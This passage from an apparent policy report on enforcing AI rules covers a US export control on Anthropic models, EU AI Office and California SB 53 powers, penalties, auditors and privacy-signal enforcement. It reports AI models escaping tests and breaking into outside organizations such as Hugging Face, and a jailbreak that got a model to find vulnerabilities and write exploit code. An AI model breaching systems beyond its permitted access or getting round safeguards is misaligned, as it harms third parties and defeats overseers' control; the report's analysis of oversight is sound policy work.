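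Anthropic could probably have identified the foreign persons on its own staff much sooner. Companies that handle controlled technology, such as chip designers, already keep track of which employees are foreign persons. With a few months' notice, large business customers might have done the same for employees who use Claude, but checking the public would have taken much longer.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

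The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern were at risk of getting the models, but he did not give details. Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the White House and then to the Treasury secretary, and said he was worried about every leading model, including those of other companies.

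Rozenshtein summarizes the account of David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5 and reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort after the company refused. The administration's worry was reasonable in principle. Anthropic itself had held back an earlier version of Mythos because of its hacking ability, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's public users from using the same abilities. If researchers could get past those safeguards within days of the launch, a foreign intelligence service might get further.

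Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed nothing unusual. When it tested other models on the same tasks, several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, even its small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order only denied Chinese intelligence capabilities it could get from a Chinese product. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but the government gave no evidence to the contrary in its letter, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

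Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a transparent and fair process. War on the Rocks published a similar argument, that even a sound technical case needs a standard procedure for testing the claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked the department on June 18 for its evidence and asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities. According to S&P Global (2026), the department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that such letters don't need the review by other departments that a license application gets.

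Some observers suspected a different motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports both this suspicion and the opposite view, that a company that keeps calling its product dangerous should expect a government to believe it. The public evidence doesn't settle the question.

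Even if the danger was as great as officials feared, nationality was a poor way to sort users. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. A Chinese intelligence officer would be unlikely to sign up under their real name, and the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic had reported in February show how easily a determined organization can get around a ban on its country. Most of the people who would have obeyed a nationality check were harmless, such as a British hospital's security team. Rozenshtein adds that the order could have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model they needed to fix.

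It is also possible that officials wanted the models off for everyone. They had asked for that by telephone four hours before the letter arrived. Export law gave them no obvious power to stop an American in the United States from using an American product, so the letter was limited to exports and foreigners. Because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, the letter had the same effect as the earlier demand. It is not publicly known whether anyone in the government planned this. If a full shutdown was the aim, the order achieved it in under five hours. A law allowing officials to suspend a dangerous model for everyone would have let them do this openly, and the only technical tool required would have been a way to turn the model off.

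Because Anthropic could not apply the order to foreign users alone, American customers lost access too. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 after losing Fable 5. Security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems had to stop. The harm to American suppliers could last longer than the outage. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, recalls that strict limits on satellites, encryption and other technologies encouraged foreign buyers to find or develop alternatives.

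### How access returned

The department's letter of June 26 replaced the nationality test, which Anthropic couldn't apply, with one it could. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter allowed Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Access now depended on whether a person worked for a listed organization, and Anthropic already knew which organizations it was serving. This let a Canadian at a listed power company use the model but not an American at an unlisted one. The list excluded far more people than a perfect nationality check would have, but Anthropic could start applying it immediately. The list didn't help with Fable 5, which was sold to the general public and remained unavailable.

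On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), his letter cites Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and those models' safeguards.

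None of the published terms requires Anthropic to verify anyone's nationality. Spencer Fane notes that the detailed commitments remain undisclosed, so Anthropic could have privately promised to do so. But Fable 5 went back on sale to users worldwide the next day, which would make little sense if the company had agreed to keep foreigners out. Anthropic's new identity check policy, which took effect a week later, accepts a driver's license, which doesn't prove nationality, so it wouldn't have satisfied the June order.

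The remedy therefore addressed what any user could get from the model. This fit the original complaint much better, because the jailbreak was a fault in the safeguards. It also required a tool that Anthropic already knew how to build.

The courts never ruled on whether access to a model is an export. Legion dropped its case once the models were available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that had represented Legion. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane complains that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for this and provides no hearing or appeal. Kessler told Congress in July that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

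If the department sent the same letter to another AI company today, that company would probably have to shut off its American customers too. The department could avoid this by naming approved organizations from the start, as it did on June 26, or by giving the company time to build a check and protecting it from penalties for occasional errors. Neither would work in an emergency involving a product with millions of anonymous users, where the practical choice is between suspending the model for everyone and fixing the safeguard while the model stays on sale.

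## Giving an enforcer the power, staff and evidence to act

The Commerce Department stopped two AI models in June with a single letter because Anthropic could not risk disobeying it. Most enforcement is slower because officials have to find out whether a company broke a rule, prove it, and impose a penalty large enough to matter to the company.

### What companies did when nobody could penalize them

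Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release, protect the models' weights from theft and develop ways to mark AI content. No agency was responsible for checking whether they complied, and a company that broke a commitment faced only embarrassment.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that measure, so the other five averaged about 54%.

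A score of zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it sensibly kept quiet about good security. The scores don't show which, and the White House couldn't find out because it had no power to demand the facts. The promises still had some value, so an enforceable rule should be judged by how much it improves on promises that were roughly half kept, rather than on no promises at all.

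### Two enforcers compared

To do better than the White House, an enforcer needs the power to demand information, examine models and impose penalties. It also needs staff who understand what they find and people outside the agency who will report problems. The EU's AI Office and California's attorney general are the public enforcers with the most relevant powers over leading developers.

| What an enforcer needs | EU's AI Office | California's attorney general |
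|---|---|---|
| Information | Formal requests, with fines for refusing | Subpoenas during an investigation |
| Access to models | Up to source code and weights | No specific power in SB 53 |
| Skilled staff | About 70 in two enforcement units | SB 53 creates no team of model testers |
| Complaints and insiders | Channels for insiders and for companies that build on a model | Protection for some employees, and a state channel for reporting incidents |
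| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The AI Office appears to have much stronger formal powers than California, but California was the first to take a leading developer to court over the summer's AI break-ins.

### Asking the companies

The AI Office has been able to use its full powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, technical compliance dialogues remain its "first tool of choice", and the formal powers are for cases where dialogue isn't enough. This approach suits an honest company that has misunderstood a rule, but it also gives a less honest one time to delay.

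Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the first formal requests, sent in August, covered how providers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. Mätzler explains that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. According to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, refusing to answer is itself an offense. The AI Office can therefore penalize a company that refuses without first proving that it was hiding anything.

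OpenAI and Anthropic received separate questions about the summer's break-ins. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, a story first published by Euronews in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Officials wanted more detail about the break-ins and about whether the agents had reached any organization based in the EU.

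On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

An earlier case shows how much the AI Office depends on companies to report incidents. In May, OpenAI's models also escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby language. Soares reports that Brussels has admitted OpenAI never filed the incident report the AI Act required. An official waiting for that report would have had no reason to know it was missing. Companies already had a duty to report in May, but they could not yet be fined.

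### Examining a model

A provider can give wrong written answers without lying, so an enforcer sometimes has to test the model directly. Under the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or when the Office needs to investigate systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work.

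1. The Commission issues a decision that specifies the access it wants, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed for the connection, since a provider could otherwise frustrate thousands of tests by answering them slowly.
2. The provider opens the model. Depending on the purpose, this can mean ordinary API access, the source code, the weights or the servers that run the model. Evaluators can get as much access as the company's own employees have.
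3. The provider may have to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.
4. The Commission's staff run the tests, or appoint independent experts to run them.

The rule on logging matters because a company that could read the evaluators' questions could train the model to answer those questions well and change nothing else.

Deep access also lets evaluators test claims that they couldn't check through a chat window. Suppose a company says its model can't help with a cyberattack. With API access, evaluators can only find out whether the safeguards stop the requests they think of. With the weights, they can remove the safeguards by further training and measure what the model can do without them, which is closer to the situation after a theft or a successful jailbreak.

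The Commission can do all of this without first opening formal proceedings. Those are a step towards a fine, so the investigations reported in December would bring OpenAI and Anthropic closer to one, but officials could already investigate both companies. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before proceedings begin if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Before imposing a fine, the Commission gives the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to answer them in writing.

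### Who does the work

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published just before the powers took effect, gives 36 as the size of the unit that evaluates models. Other counts differ slightly. A Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) put the AI Office's staff at 145, with 38 in the safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 for the two units. The figure of 36 therefore seems about right for the first unit, but it leaves out the lawyers and other staff in the second, whom the Commission will need if it wants to impose fines.

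More than 30 providers reportedly received the August requests, so the safety team has roughly one person for each. That person would have to read the replies, repeat tests, follow new releases and argue with a company that can assign dozens of engineers and lawyers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If 38 people were divided among five companies, each company would get seven or eight, which is enough for a serious inquiry but would leave the other providers nearly unsupervised.

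The skills of the European Commission's AI safety unit are probably less of a problem than its size. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (reported in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the unit. The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on October 9 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

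The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would bring the two units to about 110 people if the EU's 2027 budget funds them. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The right number can't be known yet because it depends on how often companies answer honestly the first time.

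### Complaints and insiders

An enforcer with a small staff needs other people to tell it where to look. Employees know the most, since they can see a skipped test or a misleading answer that would never show up in a published document. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to report anonymously, attach documents and answer follow-up questions. The tool opened before its users had legal protection against retaliation by employers, which began only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

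The public has a weaker channel. The form described in the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is not anonymous, and it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties on general-purpose models. A newspaper can't use it to complain that a developer left it out of a training-data summary, and a company hacked by an escaped agent can't use it to complain that the developer failed to control the risk. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers those articles, but it is for businesses that have built an AI system on somebody else's model. These businesses may hesitate to report a supplier they can't easily replace.

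Anyone can still write a letter to the AI Office, but an official complaint form produces a reference number and a record, which make it harder for an overloaded office to lose a complaint. If the form were opened to victims and researchers, the Commission would have to spend some time on weak complaints. It could limit that by asking for a specific model, a date and some evidence.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. This protection is narrower than the EU's tool, because an engineer in another department who saw the same problem might not qualify. But California also lets the public report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services.

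### Whether the AI Act reaches a model in testing

The summer's break-ins happened during tests. Under the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Lawyers told journalists in October that this exemption could put the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. A separate exemption covers models made solely for scientific research.

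The argument has some force. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act to Soares as product legislation, which centers on when a company starts to sell or use a product. A car regulator, for example, doesn't normally inspect prototypes on a private track. Some of the remedies have the same limitation, since officials can't recall a model that was never released to customers.

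The Commission maintains that a provider's duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. It can point to the duty to notify, which may begin before training ends and would be strange if the law did not cover unfinished models. A company could reply that notification only prepares for a sale. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the case think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

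A lot therefore depends on facts about each model.

- **Was it already on sale?** The exemption covers activity before release. OpenAI's flagship model Sol was one of the two that attacked Hugging Face, and if customers could already use it, later tests of the same model would be hard to describe as preceding its release.
- **Was the company using it internally?** Apollo Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI models, reads the exemption as ending with any deployment, internal or external. If employees already relied on the model for ordinary work, the company had arguably put it into service. Apollo adds that this is less certain for general-purpose models.
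- **Was the test in the real world?** The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's computers were real enough. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. An escape from a simulated environment fits that definition badly.

The Commission would have a weaker case against a company that had kept its model in the laboratory until it escaped than against one whose model was already in use. This is a problem because the unreleased model may be more dangerous. Legislators could fix it by keeping the exemption for ordinary research but withdrawing it when a test can affect someone else's computers.

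Even with a clear legal power, a regulator would need the right remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit, one of the researchers who graded the training-data summaries, points out that a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and now uses another. He suggests that regulators spell out what they could require, such as cutting off internet access during tests until the company has solved the problem. That would reduce the chance of another break-in, whereas a recall would only take a product off the market.

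### SB 53 and the Midas complaint

California's law gives officials fewer ways to inspect a company and relies more on holding the company to its own documents. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four kinds of violation by a large developer: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking its own safety framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue.

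Treating the last kind of conduct as a violation turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, tried to invoke that duty within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that rating to keep the model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

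OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. The company believed the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgment, and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project was unimpressed, since OpenAI also admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

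California does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty over the model. The Midas Project's complaint could not force either, because the group can't sue under SB 53 and the attorney general doesn't have to explain a decision not to act.

OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, since it makes sense to worry more about a model that can both hack and act alone. But the company wrote the document, interpreted it and ran the test that showed it didn't apply. If a developer can avoid a commitment because it was worded unclearly, others will learn to write unclear commitments. Developers can also weaken a framework openly, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

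Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and California could do the same with safety frameworks. A simpler improvement would be to require each framework to name the test and score that trigger each safeguard. The Midas Project would then have needed only to compare a published result with a published threshold.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which his office had been investigating since it happened. Bonta claims that poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

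Both allegations can rest on laws older than SB 53. A state can use public nuisance law against somebody who unreasonably endangers the public, and California's laws on unfair competition and false advertising have covered misleading statements by businesses for decades. The allegation of deception could also fall under SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the two allegations alone don't show which law the case will rely on.

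A charge of poor security would be much harder to bring under SB 53, because that law contains no general duty to keep a model under control. The state would have to show that OpenAI had broken its own framework or failed to report an incident. The reporting duty also has gaps. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a break-in at a software company presumably caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the behavior occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

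Older law may also expose companies to larger penalties than SB 53 does. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but a court may count each misleading advertisement or brochure as a violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. To reach that sum under SB 53, the state would have to prove at least 302 separate violations.

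If the suit succeeds on these older grounds, it will show that a state can act against a careless AI developer without a special AI law, which would support the liability argument described at the beginning. SB 53 would still be useful, because a prosecutor who alleges deception has to start from a statement, and the documents that the law forces companies to publish are good evidence of what they knew and promised.

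However, the older, general laws on nuisance are poorly suited to enforcing precautions before anybody is hurt, because a court will want to see a real or imminent danger. Bonta sued after an attack, with a known victim and an embarrassed company that had described much of what happened. The Midas complaint concerned a missing precaution before any injury, when enforcement could do the most good.

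### How much a penalty deters

A company that thinks only about money will compare the cost of obeying a rule with the penalty it expects for breaking it. If p is the chance of having to pay and F is the fine, then

expected penalty = p × F.

For the developer with $50 billion in revenue considered earlier, the EU's maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of revenue, or $1.5 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue, which the company earns in under 11 minutes.

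| Assumed chance of paying the maximum | Expected EU fine | Expected fine under SB 53, one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15 million | $10,000 |
| 10% | $150 million | $100,000 |
| 50% | $750 million | $500,000 |
| 100% | $1.5 billion | $1 million |

Suppose a thorough safety test costs $20 million. Under the EU's maximum fine, running the test would be cheaper than skipping it if the chance of being fined was above 1.3%. Under California's maximum, skipping the test would have to count as more than 20 violations for running it to be cheaper, even if the company were certain to be fined. At a 10% chance of being fined, it would have to count as more than 200.

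These figures flatter the EU, because a regulator rarely imposes the maximum and may fail to prove its case. If the AI Office had a 30% chance of detecting the breach and a 50% chance of proving it, and then imposed a fifth of the maximum, the expected fine would be

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $1.5 billion = $45 million.

That is still more than twice the cost of the test. Under the same assumptions, the figure for California is $30,000. More staff would raise the first number and access to the model would raise the second, so an enforcer can deter more with the same fine by hiring investigators.

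The third depends partly on politics. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe retaliation. A developer may reasonably conclude that the Commission will hesitate before fining another one $1.5 billion. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape enforcement for years, and four months have passed without a fine.

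Developers also risk more than fines. If a quarter of the developer's revenue came from the EU, a ban on selling there would cost it about $34 million a day and exceed the maximum fine in about six weeks. A lawsuit may frighten customers and investors, and a judge can order a company to change how it works. So SB 53 probably deters developers more than its cap on fines alone would. But if its drafters had tied the cap to revenue, as the EU did, it would have deterred large developers without depending on bad publicity. The EU's minimum ceiling of €15 million also helps deter smaller companies, since it exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million.

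### Independent auditors

Neither enforcer has enough people to check every developer's claims, so both could use outside help. In September 2026 California passed laws on independent AI auditors. Like a financial auditor, an AI auditor examines a company's claims about itself and reports whether the evidence supports them. An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex could have read OpenAI's framework before the release, asked how the company had measured autonomy, repeated the measurement and objected if the result was unconvincing. The dispute with the Midas Project would then have started with some evidence from outside OpenAI.

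Auditors may come to depend on the companies they audit. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, a strict auditor may lose the contract to a more lenient one. Auditors also rely on developers for access, and one that offends a leading developer may never see its next model. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that concealed enormous debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

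There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are hired affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they visited reduced their pollution.

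The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also simpler than testing whether an AI model would deceive its developers, and an AI auditor can be wrong without being dishonest. Even so, the whole arrangement would be easy to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, a state agency could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat a sample of their tests.

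When the European Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, the EU's implementing regulation says it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the past 12 months. The Commission doesn't have to reject an expert who has such links. This flexibility is hard to avoid while so few people can test the most advanced models, since many of them learned how by working for the companies that build them. The Commission chooses the expert itself and can end the appointment if serious doubts about the expert's independence arise later.

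An auditor the state selects can still be too friendly to a company, perhaps in the hope of a job there. If an auditor regularly passed models that the second team failed, officials could stop assigning work to that auditor and would have a reason to recheck every model the auditor had approved.

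## Testing whether the rule made the difference

Suppose a regulator fines a platform for failing to label AI images, and a year later users see labels twice as often. The platform might have improved without the fine, although the regulator will probably take the credit. The platform's software may have got better at reading origin records, or bad publicity may have pushed it to act. Lawmakers also tend to require what leading companies already do or plan to do.

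The most useful evidence comes from cases where the rule changed and the tool stayed nearly the same. Two good examples from the web are a privacy signal and a system of public logs.

### Two signals of one bit each

Do Not Track was a browser setting that added the line "DNT: 1" to every request for a web page, telling the site that the user preferred not to be tracked. The final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), explains how to send the signal and how a site can report its response, but sets no requirements for what the site must do. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, ended the work in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted it. An older California law, quoted in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), only required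 sites to disclose how they responded, so a site could comply by announcing that it ignored the signal.

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is nearly the same technology, except that the browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1". But California's privacy law lets residents forbid a business to sell or share their data, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) requires businesses to treat the signal as a valid request to stop. According to PPC Land's *GPC could cut EU consent banners but law must catch up first*, the signal has been binding in California since January 2021, and four other states have followed.

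Availability alone does not explain why many sites now obey GPC and not Do Not Track. Chrome still offered a setting for Do Not Track in July 2026, whereas Chrome users had to install an extension to send GPC, as Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*. A California law will require browsers to offer a signal like GPC from January 2027.

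The comparison is imperfect because people argued for years about what "tracking" meant, while a statute defines the request that GPC sends. GPC also arrived after many sites had installed consent-management software. Researchers could run a cleaner test today by visiting the same sites from California three times on the same day, with no signal, with Do Not Track and with GPC. Changes in the web over time could not explain any difference between the last two visits.

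Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues (2023) give an example where the place varies instead. When they visited the Washington Post's website through a California address and sent GPC, the site changed its record of their choice to "opted out". When they used an address outside California, the site recorded that California's law did not apply. The site was able to honor the signal, but whether it did depended on where the visitor seemed to be.

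### What enforcement added in California

The first penalty came 19 months after the duty began. In August 2022 the California Attorney General accused the cosmetics retailer Sephora of selling customers' data without telling them, of ignoring GPC, and of failing to fix these problems within the 30 days the law then allowed. Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. The attorney general sent notices to other businesses the same day and warned that the 30-day grace period would end on January 1, 2023.

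Almost three years passed before the next case on the state's list of examples.

| Date | Company | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million |
| July 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million |
| March 2026 | PlayOn Sports | $1.10 million |
| November 2026 | Polaris | $910,986 |
| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million |

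The Disney figure comes from The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*. Most of these penalties also covered other violations, so they don't show how large a penalty for ignoring the signal alone would be. Hertz must also test every quarter whether its opt-outs work, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). In a separate decision, the agency ordered the clothing retailer Filson to stop selling or sharing data from visitors' devices with advertising technology companies until it could certify that it complied.

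Researchers can see part of a site's response from outside. Many sites publish a *privacy string*, a short code that shows advertising companies whether the visitor has opted out. A researcher sends GPC and checks whether the string records the opt-out. Zimmeck and colleagues did this in 2022. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran later rounds in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, as did Aziz and Wilson (2026) in *One String to Rule Them All*.

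| Date | Sites tested | Share that opted the visitor out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 464 with a privacy string | 12% |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 3,226 to 3,566 that seemed to sell or share data and had a privacy string or similar record | 43% to 45% |
| August 2025 | 1,310 with the older type of string, 1,092 with the newer type | 47% for each type |

Even the 12% figure overstates GPC's effect. Of the 54 sites it counts, 16 had already opted the visitor out before GPC was sent, so only 38 sites, or 8%, changed their string in response. If the researchers had not visited the sites before sending the signal, they would have credited GPC with all 54.

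The rise after 2022 fits the theory that enforcement worked, because a binding rule had achieved little before the first penalty. A crawl of 25,000 popular sites shows the timing more clearly, with 235 sites honoring GPC in November 2022, 715 in January 2023, and only slow growth afterwards. But the grace period also ended that January, and amendments to the privacy law took effect. One amendment let businesses that honored the signal remove the "Do Not Sell" link from their home pages, which gave them a reason to comply unrelated to fines. The studies also chose their sites differently, so the table can't show how much of the rise came from Sephora's penalty.

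More than half the sites still failed this test in August 2025, and the share had barely changed since December 2023. Most of the later penalties came after that crawl, so these results don't show that the penalties failed. A joint investigation by California, Colorado and Connecticut, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *Joint state action raises stakes for Global Privacy Control compliance* describes, also came after the crawl. Someone needs to repeat the crawl with the same method before anyone can judge the effect of these actions.

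A privacy string also shows only what a site tells advertisers, so Aziz and Wilson counted tracking pixels, tiny images that notify another company of a visit. After they opted out, by GPC or other methods, 29% to 38% of sites loaded at least as many pixels as before. Some of these sites may have been within the law, since companies that work for a site under certain contracts can still receive data. Outsiders can't see those contracts.

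In March 2026 the privacy firm webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites with GPC switched on. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) reports that Google kept tracking in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies* reports that 55% of the sites set advertising cookies. Google replied that the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said it needs some cookies to operate. They have a point, because California restricts the sale and sharing of data, not cookies themselves. A smaller test in Consumer Reports' *Mixed Signals* measured something closer to what users care about, and found that 12 of 40 retailers appeared to show the testers targeted ads on other websites despite the signal.

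In April 2022, Zimmeck and colleagues also emailed 47 sites that seemed to be ignoring GPC and warned that the message might count as formal notice under the law. By August, 14 had begun to honor the signal and another had explained that the duty didn't apply to it. This result is encouraging, but some of the sites might have changed without an email. The researchers had found no address for five other sites, and none of those appears to have changed, but five sites are far too few for a useful comparison. Even if each had been as likely to change as the sites that got an email, there would have been about a one in seven chance that all five stayed the same. Emailing a random half of the sites first and comparing them with the rest would have shown much more clearly whether the emails made a difference.

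### Certificate Transparency and a private enforcer

Websites use certificates to prove that a public key belongs to them, much as signers of images do. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Somebody then used one of the certificates to spy on people in Iran. Engineers at Google proposed a remedy called Certificate Transparency, which became a published specification in 2013.

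1. The certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate. The authority usually puts the timestamps in the certificate itself.
3. The log links its entries through hashes, so that anyone who monitors it can detect a deleted or altered entry.
4. A company searches the logs for its own web address and looks for certificates it never requested.

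In 2015, certificate logs let Google discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's addresses without permission. The case also shows why a certificate authority might prefer not to log its certificates, since it pays for a system that exposes its own mistakes.

Google introduced the rule in stages through its Chrome browser. From 2015, Chrome required logging for extended validation certificates, which require a closer check of the company behind a site. If the authority had not logged one, Chrome stopped displaying the company's name beside the address. Google extended the requirement to all new Symantec certificates in 2016, and then to every publicly trusted certificate issued after April 30, 2018. Chrome then showed a full-page warning for sites with unlogged certificates. Apple adopted a similar policy in October 2018.

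The logs worked much the same way throughout, so a better tool can't explain much of the change. Voluntary practice explains some of it. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit certificate authority, had logged its certificates for years, but it didn't start putting the logs' timestamps inside the certificates until March 2018, a month before Chrome's deadline.

The staged introduction also created a comparison group. Between 2015 and 2018, the same authorities sold extended validation certificates, which Chrome's rule covered, and ordinary ones, which it mostly didn't. Comparing Chrome users with Firefox users would have been much less informative, because a website normally uses one certificate for every browser. Firefox did not require logging until 2025, but its users received logged certificates too. An analyst who found no difference between the browsers might have wrongly concluded that Chrome's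 rule had no effect.

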